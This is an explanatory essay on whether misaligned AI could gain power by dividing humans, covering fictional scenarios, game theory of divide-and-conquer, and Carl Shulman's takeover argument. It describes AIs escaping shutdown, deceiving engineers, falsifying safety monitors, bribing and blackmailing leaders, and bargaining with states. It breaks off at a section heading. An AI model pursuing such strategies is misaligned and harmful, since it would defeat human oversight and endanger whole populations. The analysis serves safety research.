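# Could misaligned AI systems play humans against each other?

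## What it means for an AI to play humans against each other

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would not endorse. People who study AI risk worry that such a system might try to gain power over humans, and they disagree about how it could do so. One possibility is that it could help some humans against others, so that it would never have to confront humanity as a whole. Governments distrust each other, companies compete, and colleagues quarrel over what to do with the AI systems they run. An AI with something valuable to offer could look for people on one side of these conflicts who would accept its help.

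*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional account by the AI Futures Project of the years from 2027 on, includes an example. American officials conclude that an AI named Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President orders its developer to shut it down, but copies have already got out. Agent-4 writes to political leaders in several dozen countries, tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and offers to help them catch up with the United States if they run it in their own data centres. The United States threatens sanctions against any country that agrees, and promises a share of American computing power to countries that refuse and open their data centres to inspection. More than a dozen governments, including India, Brazil and Russia, start using Agent-4 anyway. The researcher Carl Shulman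 described the same kind of bargain, also as a hypothetical, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023.

### The terms

Agent-4 can make its offer because an AI model is a very large file of numbers, called model weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A government can therefore revive an AI that its maker has switched off. A host state is a government that runs a misaligned AI on its own computers in return for what the AI offers. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, mostly keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Some other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models.

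Misalignment covers a wide range of behaviour, most of it very different from Agent-4's. In April 2026 Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described the everyday kind, in which AIs oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. An AI can do all of that without plotting against anyone. Playing governments off against each other requires much more. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, names three properties an AI would need before its search for power became a serious danger. It would have to outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as political strategy or persuasion; make and carry out plans based on a model of the world; and have a model that represented, with reasonable accuracy, what the AI stood to gain from power over people. Carlsmith adds that even for an AI with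 all three properties, gaining power is much harder than seeking it.

How power is spread among AIs also matters. In a unipolar world, one AI system or one AI-armed power can overrule all the others. In a multipolar world, there are several such powers, and none can overrule the rest. Carlsmith points out that humans would not necessarily be safe in a multipolar world, even if the AIs held each other in check. Chimpanzees, by comparison, have no say in how the earth is run, although no single human or human institution rules it. Humans would need to be among the parties that the others have to take into account.

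### Two directions

Divide and conquer is a strategy in which one party, the divider, uses bribes, threats, selective offers or blocked communication to keep others from uniting against it. The divider is trying to prevent a common front, in which the others agree to refuse or resist it together. The divider need not be an AI, and some people who think carefully about misaligned AI would like humans to take that role.

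A developer that cannot establish that any of its very capable AIs is trustworthy might still be able to give each one a reason to report on the others. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay, explains the reasoning and then casts doubt on it. AIs whose goals differ from humanity's probably also have goals that differ from each other's, so humans could put them in situations where each does better by betraying the other AIs and siding with humans. The simplest way is to have one AI supervise another. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject such plans as far too clever for humanity to get right on the first try.

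The plan fails if the AIs work together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies failures in groups of AI agents by what the agents want and what people want from them. Failure to cooperate is called miscoordination when the agents have the same goal and conflict when their goals differ. Collusion is cooperation where people need competition, as when pricing programs in a market settle on a high price together. In arguments about misaligned AI, collusion has the narrower meaning of cooperation among AI systems against the interests of the humans they are supposed to serve, such as when a supervising AI covers up for the AI it supervises.

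An AI that plays humans against each other does to them what humans might try to do to AIs. The humans have a common interest in refusing the AI's offers, but they may fail to act on it because each suspects that somebody else will accept. Both strategies have a decent chance of working if mutual suspicion keeps rivals apart, and both look weak if rivals usually manage to unite against an outsider. Anyone who believes that only one strategy would work has to explain what makes humans and AIs different.

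### Where humans are rivals

Governments are an obvious target. A state that is behind in AI may fear that it will soon be helpless against the leading states, and an AI could offer it military technology or faster industrial growth. The offer is also an implicit threat, since the AI can take the same goods to a neighbour. In its letter to foreign leaders, Agent-4 tells them that they are free to decline, but will then fall behind the countries that accept.

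A frontier developer's most valuable possession is its knowledge of how to train a better model. An AI that works inside the leading company may know those methods and could pass them to a competitor in exchange for computing power or protection. It could also help a competitor without an open bargain. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 helps run its developer's cybersecurity and lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. A Chinese company gets the leader's research insights, and the hackers never learn that they had inside help.

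An AI could also play people and teams within one organisation against each other. Executives may want to release a model that their safety staff want to hold back, and officials in one ministry may want a rival ministry's budget. Carlsmith lists ways an AI might get individual humans to work for it: payment, promises of wealth or power or health, persuasion, physical threats and blackmail. An AI that expected people to decide whether to shut it down could promise an ambitious executive results that would advance his career, or threaten to expose something in the private life of the engineer who wanted it shut down.

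These levels overlap. A head of state decides for a country but also has a career to protect, and Agent-4 mentions to the more corruptible leaders that its abilities could serve them personally. An AI could also divide people without offering them a deal. Carlsmith considers forms of social influence that include sowing confusion and mistrust, and damaging the channels people use to share information and coordinate. Such interference could keep governments, or the members of a single board, from uniting against the AI.

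### Two neighbouring problems

People can also use an obedient AI against other people. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, studies coups of this kind, and on the Future of Life Institute Podcast he distinguished them from the more traditional idea that AIs themselves rise up against humanity. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, makes the same distinction. It uses the term "misuse risks" for catastrophes that result from human decisions, such as a war of extinction that people fight with aligned AIs, and treats takeover by a misaligned AI separately. The distinction depends on whose goals the division serves. If a general has an AI spread lies among his opponents, he is using the AI to divide and conquer for his own goals.

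Rivalry can do great harm even when nobody is exploiting it. Developers who fear being overtaken may spend less effort on safety than any of them would like, and the combined result can be worse than anything they individually chose. Hammond and colleagues note that even AIs aligned with their owners can end up in conflict if the owners' interests diverge. An early episode in the AI Futures Project scenario shows how easily harm from rivalry could be mistaken for the work of an AI playing humans against each other. A company under commercial pressure releases a model that removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software to make it faster, and four patients die. The model is misaligned, since it knows of the danger and does not tell the engineers, but it is not setting people against each other, and the pressure to release it comes from ordinary competition.

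The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Training methods that reliably gave AIs the goals their developers intended would address the problem of an AI that plots for itself, but they would not restrain a would-be dictator and might give him a more reliable tool. A treaty that slowed competition would help reduce unplanned harm. It would also leave fewer people desperate enough to accept a scheming AI's help, though it would not change the AI's goals.

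The three problems are likely to occur together. A host state believes it is using the AI while the AI is using the state, and both have the opportunity to do so because of a race that neither started. An outside observer might find it hard to tell who was manipulating whom.

### The field in late 2026

An AI can only exploit rivalries that exist, and the leading AI developers are now very close rivals. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), three of them released flagship models within ten days that month, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 out on the 9th, three of Google's Gemini 4 models between the 10th and 18th, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, with 65 points. Artificial Analysis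 (2026), the independent firm that runs the index, put GPT-6.2 Astra second. Two months earlier, it had Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first on 53 points, with Meta's best model at 48.

The models' ranking also depends on the task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores on two tests for Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. On a test of long software projects, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%. On a test of office workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%, Fable 5.2 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra 41.4%.

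Chinese developers are not far behind, and they lead among open-weight models, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) observed in July. That month, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), published by the research institute Epoch AI, measured the gap more systematically, using models released up to May. On average, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by about as much as OpenAI's GPT-5 trailed GPT-5.5. The gap was smaller still on a leaderboard where users vote between pairs of answers. The United Nations University reported that four American and two Chinese developers were within 25 Elo points of each other in March. Under the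 usual formula, a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of the votes.

All of these figures are for publicly available models. Edwards and Emberson warn that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable systems, so the true gap is probably wider than four months. With that caveat, the present field looks much like the AI Futures Project scenario, in which three American companies are a month apart and the leading Chinese company is more than six months behind.

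It is less clear whom this favours. A government shut out of American AI can already download a strong Chinese model and run it without bargaining with a fugitive AI. The fugitive can add only its lead over the free model. A lead of a few months may matter far more to a general staff than to a finance ministry, particularly if progress is fast. On the other hand, an open-weight model that proved to be misaligned would not need to escape, and its developer could not recall it.

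The closeness may not be temporary. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project would keep it on purpose. His plan, described in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), would let several companies in several countries reach comparable levels, so that no single project could build an overwhelming lead.

### The views and the disputed questions

Some writers hold that a misaligned AI would gain power mainly by dividing humans, because some government or company would always accept its offer. Others think that humans can stay safe among powerful AIs by dividing the AIs, giving each one a reason to resist the rest. A third group expects mixed coalitions, with both humans and AIs on every side of a conflict.

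Much of the disagreement is about whether AIs with different goals would cooperate with each other better than rival humans do, and whether rival humans would accept an AI as an ally when they had reason to suspect its motives. People also disagree about how well AI systems persuade and negotiate when dealing with several parties at once, and whether rival governments and companies can act together when each stands to gain by not cooperating.

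## How a third party divides a group: the game theory

To study why rivals fail to unite, game theorists write down what each party can choose and how well it does under every combination of choices. Their work on divide and conquer is mostly about dictators, monopolists and defendants in lawsuits, but the reasoning applies to any divider with something to offer, including an AI.

### The stag hunt

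The standard model of fragile cooperation is the stag hunt, named after a story in Rousseau. Two hunters lie in wait for a stag, which they can bring down only together. When a hare runs past, either hunter could leave his post and catch it alone, but the other would then go home with nothing. Half a stag is worth more than a hare, so each hunter wants to stay if he expects the other to stay. If he expects the other to leave, he wants to chase the hare too. The hunt therefore has two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither hunter would depart from on his own: both wait, or both chase hares. Even if neither hunter is greedy or hostile, the hunt can fail because one doubts the other, or suspects that the other doubts him.

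*A Stag Hunt Account and Defense of Transnational Labour Standards* (Hyde, 2004) applies the game to states. India, Pakistan and Bangladesh might all gain from a common rule on child labour, but a government that expects its neighbours to break the rule does best to break it too.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the temptation to defect is stronger. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Two self-interested players who meet only once will defect. If they expect to meet many times, with no fixed last round, they may still cooperate, because a player who defects in one round loses the other's cooperation in later ones.

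*Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) treats the maxim as a label for several related tactics and sorts them by which of these two games the group is playing. It adds a third party who is not a player but would be harmed if the players cooperated. This outsider can sabotage the players' communication, pay bribes or impose penalties. The paper's applications include imperialism, labour law, antitrust law and the settlement of lawsuits.

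### An illustration with two states

Suppose a misaligned AI offers each of two rival states weapons designs and economic help if that state runs it. Each state accepts or refuses without knowing what the other will do. The numbers in the table are invented and represent how well each state fares.

| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
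| **A accepts** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If both states refuse, they keep control of their own affairs. A state that accepts alone gains an advantage over its rival but now depends on an AI it cannot control, so it gets 6, and its outgunned rival gets 0. If both accept, their new weapons give neither an advantage, and both depend on the AI.

Let p be the probability A assigns to B refusing. If A refuses, it gets 10 with probability p and nothing otherwise, for an average of 10p. If A accepts, it gets an average of 6p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 4p. Refusing is therefore at least as good as accepting when 10p ≥ 2 + 4p, which means p ≥ 1/3. The same calculation applies to State B.

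This condition is easy to meet. A government that has no idea what its rival will do, and so treats accepting and refusing as equally likely, expects a payoff of 5 from refusing and 4 from accepting. An AI that made only this offer would therefore need the governments to mistrust each other deeply.

The AI can do better with a bribe. Suppose it promises a bonus b to a state that accepts alone. That state now gets 6 + b, so accepting is worth 2 + (4 + b)p on average, and a state refuses only if p is at least 2/(6 − b). A bonus of 2 raises this threshold from 1/3 to 1/2, and a bonus of 3 raises it to 2/3. With a bonus of 4, a state refuses only if it is certain that its rival will refuse. Above 4, accepting is dominant, meaning that it is better whatever the other state does. If B refuses, A gets more than 10 by accepting instead of 10 by refusing, and if B accepts, A gets 2 instead of 0. Both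 states therefore accept, and each gets 2 instead of the 10 it would have had if both had refused. The AI owes no bonus, because neither state accepted alone.

Military advantage is a realistic example of a bonus for being the only one to accept, since it is worth most to a state whose rival lacks it. If an AI offered each of two enemies a decisive weapon, it would in effect be promising each a bonus that disappears if both accept.

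Sabotaging communication changes p, each state's estimate of the chance that the other will refuse, but not the payoffs. Suppose each state puts p at 60%, so both would turn down the plain offer. A forged report that the rival is already preparing a data centre for the AI could push p below 1/3, the level needed for a state to refuse. An AI that also offered a bonus of 3 would need no forgery, because the bonus raises that level to 2/3 and 60% is already below it.

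Threats help the AI less here. If it threatens to use its host's weapons to take a further d from any state that refuses alone, the threshold becomes (2 + d)/(6 + d), which is 1/2 when d is 2 and 2/3 when d is 6. The threshold stays below 1 however large d is, because if both states refuse, the AI has no host and cannot carry out the threat.

The states can defend themselves by penalising acceptance. A bonus of 5 makes accepting dominant and turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose any state that accepts also loses k, perhaps through sanctions. If B refuses, A gets 10 by refusing and 11 − k by accepting. If B accepts, A gets 0 by refusing and 2 − k by accepting. Any penalty above 2 makes refusal better in both cases, so both states refuse and nobody has to impose the penalty. A penalty between 1 and 2 only restores the stag hunt. At 1.5, each state refuses if it thinks the other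 is at least 50% likely to refuse.

The penalty has to be a credible commitment, meaning a promise or threat that others have reason to believe because breaking it would be impossible or would hurt whoever made it. This is hard to arrange because sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, and a state that has accepted the AI may be much stronger by the time the penalty is due. If each state thinks there is only an even chance that a penalty of 3 is real, the penalty counts for 1.5, which returns them to the stag hunt. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States relies on such a threat when it announces sanctions.

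### When the states meet again

Now suppose the AI renews its offer every year, with the bonus still at 5. Each state refuses until the other accepts, then accepts every year after that. Let δ measure how much a state cares about next year compared with this one, from 0 for not at all to 1 for equally. Loyalty brings 10 every year, which is worth 10/(1 − δ) in total. Betrayal brings 11 once and 2 in every later year, which is worth 11 + 2δ/(1 − δ). A state does at least as well by staying loyal if δ is at least 1/9, so even quite shortsighted governments could hold out.

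The AI can raise the minimum δ by offering a larger bonus, and a bonus of 20 raises it to 2/3. Secrecy also raises the minimum. With a bonus of 5, if the betrayed state takes an extra year to find out, the traitor collects 11 twice, and δ must be at least 1/3. The AI could also punish both states for every year they refuse, if it had a way to, but it would have to keep doing so for as long as they held out, whereas it has to provide a bonus only if a state accepts.

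Repetition protects the states only if later rounds take place on roughly equal terms. If a government expects whichever state accepts the AI's help first to win the contest permanently, it has little reason to weigh future years, and its δ is close to zero. The protection therefore depends largely on how quickly that help would become decisive.

### Bribes that nobody collects

Research on dictatorship contains an idea closely related to the unpaid bonus. Mobutu Sese Seko ruled the Congo for 32 years and Rafael Trujillo the Dominican Republic for 31, and both enriched themselves at the expense of almost everyone else. In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2003) asked how such rulers stay in power when hardly anyone outside a small clique benefits from them.

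In their model, a ruler taxes two groups of producers. Together, the groups could remove him and set up a democracy that would leave both better off. One group has to propose this to the other, and the ruler can make the second group a counteroffer before it answers. He can fund the counteroffer with everything he has, including foreign aid, income from natural resources and punitive taxes on the group that made the proposal. If that is enough to buy the second group's support, the first group foresees that its plan would fail and never proposes it. The ruler then goes on exploiting both groups without paying a bribe or punishing anyone.

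Anyone who looked for evidence of division in such a country would find none, and might conclude that people were content. An AI's hold on a group of governments could be equally hard to see. Still, the pure case is probably rare. Acemoglu and colleagues note that in most of the recorded examples the rulers did pay and punish, and they suspect this is because people who are unsure what the ruler can pay will sometimes test him.

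In the model, the tactic works better on groups that care little about the future, and for rulers with plenty of aid or mineral wealth to spend. But mineral wealth can also work against the ruler, because patient groups may want to take it for themselves. Productive groups are harder to buy off, since they have more to gain from democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the cattle owners of Botswana and the sugar planters of Mauritius may have restrained their governments for this reason.

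In the model, the ruler can divide the groups mainly because he can speak before the second group replies and can treat the groups differently. An AI would similarly have to learn of a planned agreement while some government was still undecided, and be free to offer that government special terms. An AI that already worked inside several ministries might hear of a plan early, but one that had to rely on public announcements could easily be too late.

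Lawmakers can use an uncollected reward for good ends, such as deterring bribery. *A Disruption Mechanism for Bribes* (2014) proposes that when a citizen bribes an official, the state should offer amnesty and a bounty to whichever of the two first gets the other punished. If the bounty is larger than the bribe, the official gains more by confessing than by keeping the money. The citizen knows this, so he does not offer the bribe, and the state has no bounty to pay. People who want AIs to inform on each other have much the same idea, except that humans would be dividing AIs.

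### Larger groups

With more than two parties, a divider may not have to win everybody over. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, showed this for a monopolist that asks its customers to sign contracts promising not to buy from anyone else. They called the exclusion "naked" because the contracts' only purpose is to keep rivals out. Chicago School economists had argued that such contracts could not be profitable, because a monopoly price costs customers more than it earns the monopolist, so the monopolist could never afford to compensate them for signing.

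That argument breaks down if a rival firm needs a minimum number of customers to cover its costs. Suppose there are 100 customers and the rival needs 15. Once 86 have signed, the rival stays away, and the other 14 pay the monopoly price as well. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing, so he will do it for a tiny payment. If he expects the others to refuse, he refuses too. This is a stag hunt with 100 players. The customers lose the chance to hold out together if the monopolist's profits from all 100 would cover full compensation for 86. Everybody then knows that the monopolist could pay for enough signatures, so each customer expects the others to sign and accepts a tiny payment himself.

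A monopolist that cannot afford full compensation may still succeed by approaching customers one after another. In an example from Rasmusen and colleagues, it needs 90 signatures out of 100. Each customer loses 14 under monopoly, and the monopolist earns 10 from each. Compensating 90 customers would cost 1,260, more than the total profit of 1,000. But suppose it has already paid the first 70 in full, at a cost of 980. It would now pay 280 for the last 20 signatures, because the remaining 30 customers are worth 300 to it, and the customers can work this out. The next ten see that exclusion will go ahead whether or not they sign, so they sign for nothing, and the rest follow.

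A ban on running a misaligned AI could be in the same position as the rival firm. If inspections are worthwhile only when most countries with large data centres take part, the AI needs just enough hosts to make the ban pointless, and later hosts will agree in return for little.

The economists Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected part of this analysis. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) accepted the correction in a reply, *Naked Exclusion*, and restated the part that still held. Contracts that shut out a rival are normally too expensive to be worthwhile, and are profitable only under limited conditions, one of which concerns the scale at which firms must operate. According to *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2016), this line of research had found two ways for the seller to exclude a rival. It can rely on the buyers' failure to coordinate, or it can make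 unequal offers, buying off some buyers so that the others give up.

Unequal offers are the more dependable method because they do not require the group to be pessimistic. The divider makes the first member an offer worth taking whatever the others do, the second an offer worth taking if the first accepts, and so on. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, proves for a large class of models that a divider who expects the group to coordinate against the divider's interests can do no better than this chain of offers.

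In the illustration with two states, the AI could pay A slightly more than 4 for accepting, whatever B did. A would accept, and B, now choosing between 0 and 2, would accept without being paid. Even A would be worse off than if both had refused, with a little over 6 instead of 10. The AI would have to make this payment, whereas the earlier bonus for a sole accepter cost nothing because it depended on what the other state did. Chan remarks that a divider who can write contracts that depend on what others do usually finds it easy to divide a group, but that many real dividers cannot write such contracts.

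In most of these models, everyone sees every offer. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer found that the scheme of unequal offers fails when buyers see only their own, provided that a buyer who gets a surprising offer either doesn't change their beliefs about the other offers or assumes that the seller chose those offers to suit itself. A buyer who is offered nothing then has no proof that anyone else has been bought off, and no reason to think that holding out is hopeless. An AI that bargained secretly with a dozen governments would face the same problem. It might have to publicise its first generous deal to get later governments to accept less.

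Talk among the members of a group can also backfire. In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) had people play a monopolist seller and its buyers in a laboratory experiment. When the seller had to offer all buyers the same terms, letting the buyers communicate made exclusion less likely and the offers more generous. When the seller could offer buyers different terms, it responded to communication by turning to divide-and-conquer offers. If buyers could communicate, exclusion was more likely when the seller could vary the terms than when it couldn't.

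A rule against special terms might therefore help the group more than better communication would. Che and Spier (2007), in *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement*, reach a similar conclusion about lawsuits in which one defendant faces many plaintiffs. The defendant gets them to settle for less than their claims are jointly worth, and they do worse the more of them there are. They can protect themselves by paying one another, voting on settlements, or promising in advance to reject discriminatory offers. A payment would also work for the two states. If the bonus is 5 and a state that accepts alone owes its rival more than 2, refusing is again better whatever the other state does. However, someone would have to collect the debt from a state with an AI on its side.

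### Resistance in the laboratory

The most detailed experiments on resisting a divider use a game that the political scientist Barry Weingast devised in the 1990s to study how citizens restrain their rulers. For *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2012) ran the game with students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia, and compared the results with sessions from their earlier study. The two sets of sessions had 522 participants in total.

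Each group has a leader and two other players. If the leader leaves them alone, he gets 6 and they get 8 each. If he picks one as a victim, the victim loses 6 and the leader gains 3, because half of what he takes is destroyed. He passes 1 of the 3 to the other player, the beneficiary. The leader then has 8, the victim 2 and the beneficiary 9. The two players decide separately whether to resist, and each player who resists loses 1. If both resist, the leader gets 0 and they get 7 each. If only one resists, the leader's division stands, minus the 1 that player loses. The leader can also take 6 from both players at once, which gives him 12 unless both resist.

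A beneficiary who cares only about money never resists, because accepting brings 9 and resisting brings only 7 or 8. The victim knows this and doesn't resist either, so in a single round among selfish players the leader always robs somebody. Weingast showed that repetition could change this. If the players resist every attack, and each knows that the leader will rob both of them from then on if either fails to resist even once, a beneficiary who takes 9 today gets 2 in every later round. With these payoffs, resisting is worthwhile for anyone who values the next round at more than a quarter of the present one.

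Cason and Mui pointed out that repetition also helps the leader. He can watch which beneficiary resists and make that player the next victim. Someone who dislikes the robbery enough to give up money to stop it might still keep quiet, fearing that the current victim would not help them in return.

To see which effect was stronger, they varied how long groups stayed together. In some sessions the computer formed new groups every round. In others a group lasted for eight rounds, for all 50, or until an eight-sided die came up 8. In half of these conditions the two players could send each other a single message before choosing, saying whether they intended to resist. The messages were not binding, and the leader could not see them. The figures below leave out the first 20 rounds, when people were still learning.

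| How long groups lasted | Leader attacked, no messages | Leader attacked, with messages | Both resisted a division, no messages | Both resisted a division, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Until the die ended it | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| All 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

Some leaders tried to rob both players early on, but the players resisted together 69% of the time. Robbing both gave the players a common interest in resisting, and the leaders learned to avoid it. After the first ten rounds, 95.5% of attacks were attempts to divide the players.

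Repetition alone did not protect the players well. Without messages, leaders still attacked in at least two thirds of rounds, and the drop in attacks from the one-round baseline was clearly significant only in groups that stayed together throughout. Messages alone, with new groups every round, protected players about as well as the best form of repetition without messages. Combining repetition and messages worked best, although results varied widely between sessions. With 50 rounds and messages, leaders attacked 10% of the time in one session and 94.4% in another.

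The leaders did go after people who resisted. In nine of the eight-round games where leaders kept attacking almost to the end, only the beneficiary resisted in the first round. In eight of those nine, the leader made that beneficiary the next victim. But resistance sometimes worked. A beneficiary resisted in 26 of the 30 games where the leader tried a division at some point but eventually left the players alone.

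Cason and Mui then tested directly whether fear of the leader kept people from resisting. They shuffled the players' labels every round so that the leader could no longer tell who had resisted. Resistance by beneficiaries rose from 12.8% to 30.2%, and joint resistance from 8.4% to 24.8%, even though players could not send messages. Hiding the players' identities raised joint resistance at least as much as letting them talk did in groups that lasted equally long.

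The beneficiary's message mattered most. When both players announced that they would resist, they succeeded in 48% to 70% of cases, depending on the condition. When the beneficiary did not announce resistance, the rate of joint resistance never exceeded 4%, however determined the victim sounded. If the two states in the illustration were not equals, the message to wait for would be from the state that the AI had offered better terms.

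Cason and Mui conclude that rulers have a motive to monitor what their subjects say to each other. An AI with access to government networks might be able to read those messages and identify a beneficiary who was wavering. But the leader in the experiment could rob people from the first round by pressing a key, while a fugitive AI without a host could only make promises.

### What the models take for granted

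All these dividers can deliver what they offer, and the others believe that they will. Doubt about the AI's promise weakens its offer. If a state thinks the AI would keep its promise with probability q, a bonus of b is worth only qb to that state. A bonus of 5 makes accepting dominant only if q is above 0.8. The AI could promise 10 instead, which would require q above only 0.4, but governments may find a large promise from an AI they distrust harder to believe than a modest one.

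A divider does not always want the others divided, though the models also tend to assume that it does. The political science blog Duck of Minerva describes a model by Brenton Kenkel in which a conqueror demands tribute from several groups. Groups that fight each other resist the conqueror less, but they also produce less, and the lost production outweighs the weaker resistance. The conqueror gains by exploiting existing quarrels but would prefer a united population. The exception is a land with rich natural resources and unproductive people, where fighting destroys little that the conqueror wants. A misaligned AI would have this reason to keep rivalries from turning into wars only while it needed human workers to build its chips and power stations.

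The members of the group also have to gain from unity, and sometimes one does not. Suppose that state B is far behind A, so B gets only 5 if both refuse. B gets 6 if it accepts alone, and if A accepts, B gets 2 by accepting too instead of 0 by refusing. B therefore accepts without any bonus. A expects this and accepts too, so both end up with 2. This happens without any trick by the AI, and better communication would not help, because B would truthfully say that it was going to accept.

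A can change this by promising B a payment of 2 if both refuse. Joint refusal is then worth 8 to A and 7 to B, and neither wants to accept alone. The American offer of computing power in the AI Futures Project's scenario is a payment of this sort. The payment only turns the game into a stag hunt, and a more fragile one than before, because A must now believe B is at least 50% likely to refuse, and B must believe A is at least two-thirds likely to refuse.

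## The view that a misaligned AI would gain power by dividing humans

On this view, a misaligned AI would start out dependent on humans. It would need computers to run on, and people to build things for it and stop its enemies from shutting it down. It could get this help from humans who feared other humans more than they feared the AI. As its helpers grew stronger, everyone else would have more reason to join them or make a deal with them.

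### An escaped AI with something to sell

Carl Shulman gave an early and full statement of the argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thought that if an AI takeover is likely, it shouldn't be hard to sketch a few ways it could happen. He was answering an objection that Patel expected Eliezer Yudkowsky to make, that nobody should expect to be able to describe a takeover in advance, since a strong chess program will beat you even though you can't predict its moves. Shulman replied that people can still describe how good players win, by building up a position and later converting it into captures. To think about how an AI might bargain with human factions, he suggested asking how much leverage it would have if it were only as good at politics as effective human politicians, which he regarded as a lower bound.

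In Shulman's account, misaligned AIs would first take control of the computers that people use to monitor and correct them. Because all the safeguards are software, the AIs could then make every one of them report that things were going well. After that, they could wait while humans built more data centres, robots and automated weapons, and then make the machines stop taking orders. Rivalry would help them, because each great power would build robot armies for fear of the others, but the AIs wouldn't have to make a deal with anyone. Bargaining is mainly a strategy for AIs that have to move early, perhaps because they expect newer AIs to replace them or humans to find them out. These AIs would control very little hardware of their own and would have to get it from humans.

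The case for the bargain rests on distrust between great powers. Shulman argued that if they distrust each other enough to neglect precautions against misaligned AI, countries behind the frontier will plausibly trade a great deal for the most advanced systems. The conditions that let a dangerous AI escape would therefore also make some countries willing to bargain with it.

An escaped AI could bargain by offering a copy of its weights. Shulman imagined it approaching a state such as North Korea that is at odds with the leading powers, or a great power such as China or Russia. The AI would ask for workers and infrastructure to build robots and data centres under the AI's control, and in return would offer the technology to catch up. He thought the knowledge in such an AI might be worth as much as the planet.

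Shulman granted that buyers would worry about the AI cheating them, but pointed out that they could immediately verify the benefits of some things it offered. For example, a government could check that a chip designed by the AI was faster than its old one without having to trust the AI. But the government still couldn't test what the AI would do with the data centre it received in return.

Each government would also have to consider that, if it refused, the leading powers would carry on without it and some other country or organisation might take the deal.

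Shulman combined these offers with threats. Governments would have to treat an AI that could kill most of their citizens much as they treat a nuclear power, and might not dare to destroy its data centres. Patel asked whether leaders wouldn't rather lose most of their people than lose power to an AI for good. Shulman thought leaders who faced certain death might prefer to accept promises that could turn out to be true. The AI could also spare whoever surrendered, which would give each country a reason to surrender before the rest. In the earlier example with two states, threats were of little use to the AI because it had no weapons until it had a host. An AI with its own means of mass killing could make threats without a host, but it would also need a host less.

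### Would any government be so foolish?

Patel found it hard to believe that a government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies. He could imagine an AI posing as a criminal gang to rent computers, but he hoped that even China and Russia would turn down an open bargain with an AI.

Shulman replied, "One might hope that," and listed arguments the AI could make. It could ask why it should obey officials it had no part in choosing. It could also say that it did not want to harm humans, and that keeping them alive and treating its helpers well would require little from it. Shulman thought this last promise was not totally unbelievable. It is probably the AI's best argument, because a government that was sure it would otherwise lose might take the chance. The AI could remind each government that others might accept its offer. It might also know a lot about the leaders personally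 from hacked files, and could threaten their lives as well as their countries.

Patel then offered an example that supported Shulman's view. For decades, Lyndon Johnson convinced segregationists in the American South that he was their ally, and they helped him rise. As president, he did the opposite of what they had expected. But Johnson's backers thought he was one of them, while an AI that its maker had publicly shut down would start with a much worse reputation. Shulman's own example was the conquest of Mexico, in which local allies did most of the fighting for a small foreign force.

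Shulman argued that the more the AI could strengthen its allies, the fewer it would need. He recalled that in the American-led invasions of Iraq, the two sides' losses differed by a factor of about 100, in large part because one side had accurate weapons. An AI could improve its allies' aim and intelligence analysis before they had built much new equipment, and they might soon be too dangerous to attack. Patel objected that the Taliban and the Vietcong had beaten far better armed opponents. Shulman thought those opponents had lost because legal and moral limits kept them from crushing an insurgency, and that an AI with access to billions of phones could watch everybody. If he is right, governments have to refuse the AI's bargain at the start, because they can't count on a later uprising to undo it.

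Shulman put less weight on propaganda. When Patel brought up superhuman chatbots that destroy a country's morale, Shulman answered that none of this was "a magic weapon", since people put up a lot of resistance to persuasion. He saw propaganda as one of several tools the AI could use. This makes his argument hard to refute, because ruling out one tool leaves the others. It is also hard to tell how much of the AI's success would come from dividing humans and how much from its ability to kill them.

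### A race, a theft and an alliance

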